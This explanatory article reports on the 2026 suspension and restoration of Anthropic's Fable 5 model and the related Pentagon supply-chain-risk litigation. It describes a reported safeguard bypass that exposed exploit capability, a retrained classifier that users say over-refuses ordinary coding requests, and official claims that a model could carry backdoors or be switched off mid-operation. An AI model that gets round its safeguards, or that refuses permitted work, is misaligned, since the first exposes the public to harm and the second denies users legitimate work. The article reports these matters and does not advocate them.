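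The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5, including those employed by Anthropic.

### Friday night, channel by channel

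At 9:01 pm, the software developer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and in Claude Code. He was also running a script that sent a greeting to the model through the API about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 9:58 pm, and a minute later the API returned an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8 instead. Willison (2026) published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

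AWS had posted its notice at 9:26 pm, according to *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), by the outage tracker Pingoru. In it, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic had to ask because AWS runs the copies of the models on Bedrock.

| Channel | Who runs the model | How access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app and direct API | Anthropic | Anthropic turns the model off |
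| Claude Platform on AWS, and Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic turns the model off |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS revokes access at Anthropic's request |
| Google-managed Claude | Google | Google revokes access, presumably also on request |
| Gateways and customers' products | One of the companies above | Requests fail once the channel behind them closes |

Withdrawing a model from Bedrock therefore depends on AWS's cooperation. AWS cooperated within about four hours of the order. It had good reason to, since it is an American company and had reported the problem itself. A foreign cloud company might want its own lawyers to read the order first.

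Downstream products also lost the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) lists Bedrock, Foundry and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot among the affected services, and reports that running sessions failed while new requests silently fell back to another model. On gateways, calls to Fable returned errors, but Anthropic's other models kept working. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* advised programmers to specify an exact model so that their traffic wouldn't silently switch to one they hadn't budgeted for.

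A silent switch between models could also hide continued use of a suspended one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to check whether any supplier was still routing requests to the suspended models through a managed service or secondary platform. A company whose software requests "the latest Claude" might not know which model it had been using.

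### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

In its own app, Anthropic may know a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. The order covered a French engineer working in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris, so a block based on location would have missed the engineer and wrongly blocked the American.

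On the direct API, Anthropic usually doesn't know who the end user is, let alone their nationality. User codes and ID checks on the organisation don't reveal it either.

Cloud platforms add another company between Anthropic and the user, but no information about the user's nationality. A study app on Bedrock might have 10,000 users without AWS, Anthropic or the app's maker ever having asked their nationality. A bank that uses Claude only for its staff is better placed because it probably has their employment records, but it would still have to connect those records to every tool that calls the model. Greenberg Traurig notes that the controls could extend to automated agents and internal software if foreign employees or contractors can reach the model through them.

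Anthropic could have complied more narrowly if every user had already proved their nationality. That would be a lot to require for a check that does little against misuse, since attackers and security testers can hold the same passport. Knowing the customer did speed up the return of Mythos 5, however. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June, five days before Fable 5 came back for the public. Mythos 5 has looser safeguards than Fable 5, so officials seem to have given more weight to who would use the model than to its safeguards.

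### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If the safeguards on Fable 5 fail, a member of the public could get the same abilities, which Anthropic meant for a few vetted partners. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. On that view, a credible report of a bypass justified acting before anyone knew how extensive the bypass was.

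The government may also have believed that someone had already used the bypass. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China, though it was unclear what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised this with the company. Stored prompts from those three days might have helped to show whether the group had used the bypass, at least on the channels Anthropic could search, but Anthropic has not published the results of any search.

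Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic later tested them. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because all current safeguards have some weakness. The letter it received gave no details of the concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

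Anthropic ran these comparisons and had an interest in the result. Its first statement described only the discovery of minor, known flaws and omitted the exploit code that the company acknowledged on 30 June. If the comparisons are right, though, the shutdown took little away from attackers, who could turn to other models, including a Chinese one that an order to Anthropic could not affect. The comparisons don't address the government's other concern, about what the next bypass might release.

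Critics suspected a different motive for the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as dangerous.

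### What changed before the return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own apps and API on 1 July. It promised to restore the model on cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock that same day, at least for some customers.

The main technical change was an improved classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 as usual. Someone who kept retrying might occasionally get an answer, but Anthropic says it would lack the detail to help an attacker. Anthropic reports no retraining of Fable itself. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one.

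Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong. If they rated the old ones that highly, it is harder to see why the fault required a worldwide shutdown.

The change hurt honest users, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained that the model had become worse at programming.

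Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious bypasses. It and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses. Under the proposal, the rating depends on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion. A shared scale could have made the two sides' argument that Friday more precise, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

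### Government networks

Anthropic has much less control over models on national security networks. Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used versions called Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but the scoring system can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Its usage policy for the department is only a contractual promise, which it has no technical means of enforcing.

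The model doesn't change after delivery. To make changes, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. Anthropic can't reach the running model on Bedrock either, but it could ask AWS to revoke access there. On a military network, it would have to ask the customer.

Government agencies don't automatically get this arrangement. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

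### Could Anthropic disable a model the military was using?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over two contractual limits. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

In a memo supporting that decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. He also said the company had wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said he was referring to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits.

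Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no access to Claude once the military deployed it, and no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026) reported. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California likewise found it undisputed that Anthropic lacked backdoor access to deployed models. By then the government had backed away from arguing otherwise. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. Lin ruled that the department had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside the designation under the first law.

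In April, the appeals court in Washington had asked more broadly whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority focused on what happens before delivery, and decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product, even if the company means well. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had trained its contractual limits into the model.

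The two rulings can both stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the other case covers "any person". The majority's argument doesn't depend on the developer having a remote switch, because a developer that can't change a model after delivery has still shaped how it behaves. The department can test for unwanted refusals, but tests can't cover every situation in a war.

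The argument is weak because it covers so much else. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in the National Law Review, warns that the government could also treat a supplier as a risk because the supplier can send software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop hostile sabotage. She wrote that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

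On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the September ruling still stood.

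### A safeguard for some customers, a threat to others

In June, the government complained that Anthropic would not change or withdraw its model quickly enough. In the Pentagon case, the government treated the company's ability to shape the model as a danger. These positions are partly compatible, because officials wanted to make the final decision in both cases. Anthropic also wanted to limit how others, including the government, used its model.

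The withdrawal of Fable 5 gave customers abroad reason to fear losing access to AI models. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model when it was withdrawn. The hospitals had no part in the test that led to the withdrawal. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can cut it off.

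A fixed copy of the kind the military uses would protect a customer from a withdrawal, but it would also preserve any flaw in the model. If someone found a serious bypass in Claude Gov, Anthropic could train a replacement but couldn't make the military install it, or check whether anyone had already used the bypass. That may be acceptable on a closed network with vetted users, but in a public app anyone who heard about the bypass could use it.

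For most companies, the practical protection is a second model, tested and ready to take over. devtake recommends one from another developer, but that may not help if both developers are in the same country. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the same weeks. A European hospital that kept two American models ready could have been unable to use either.
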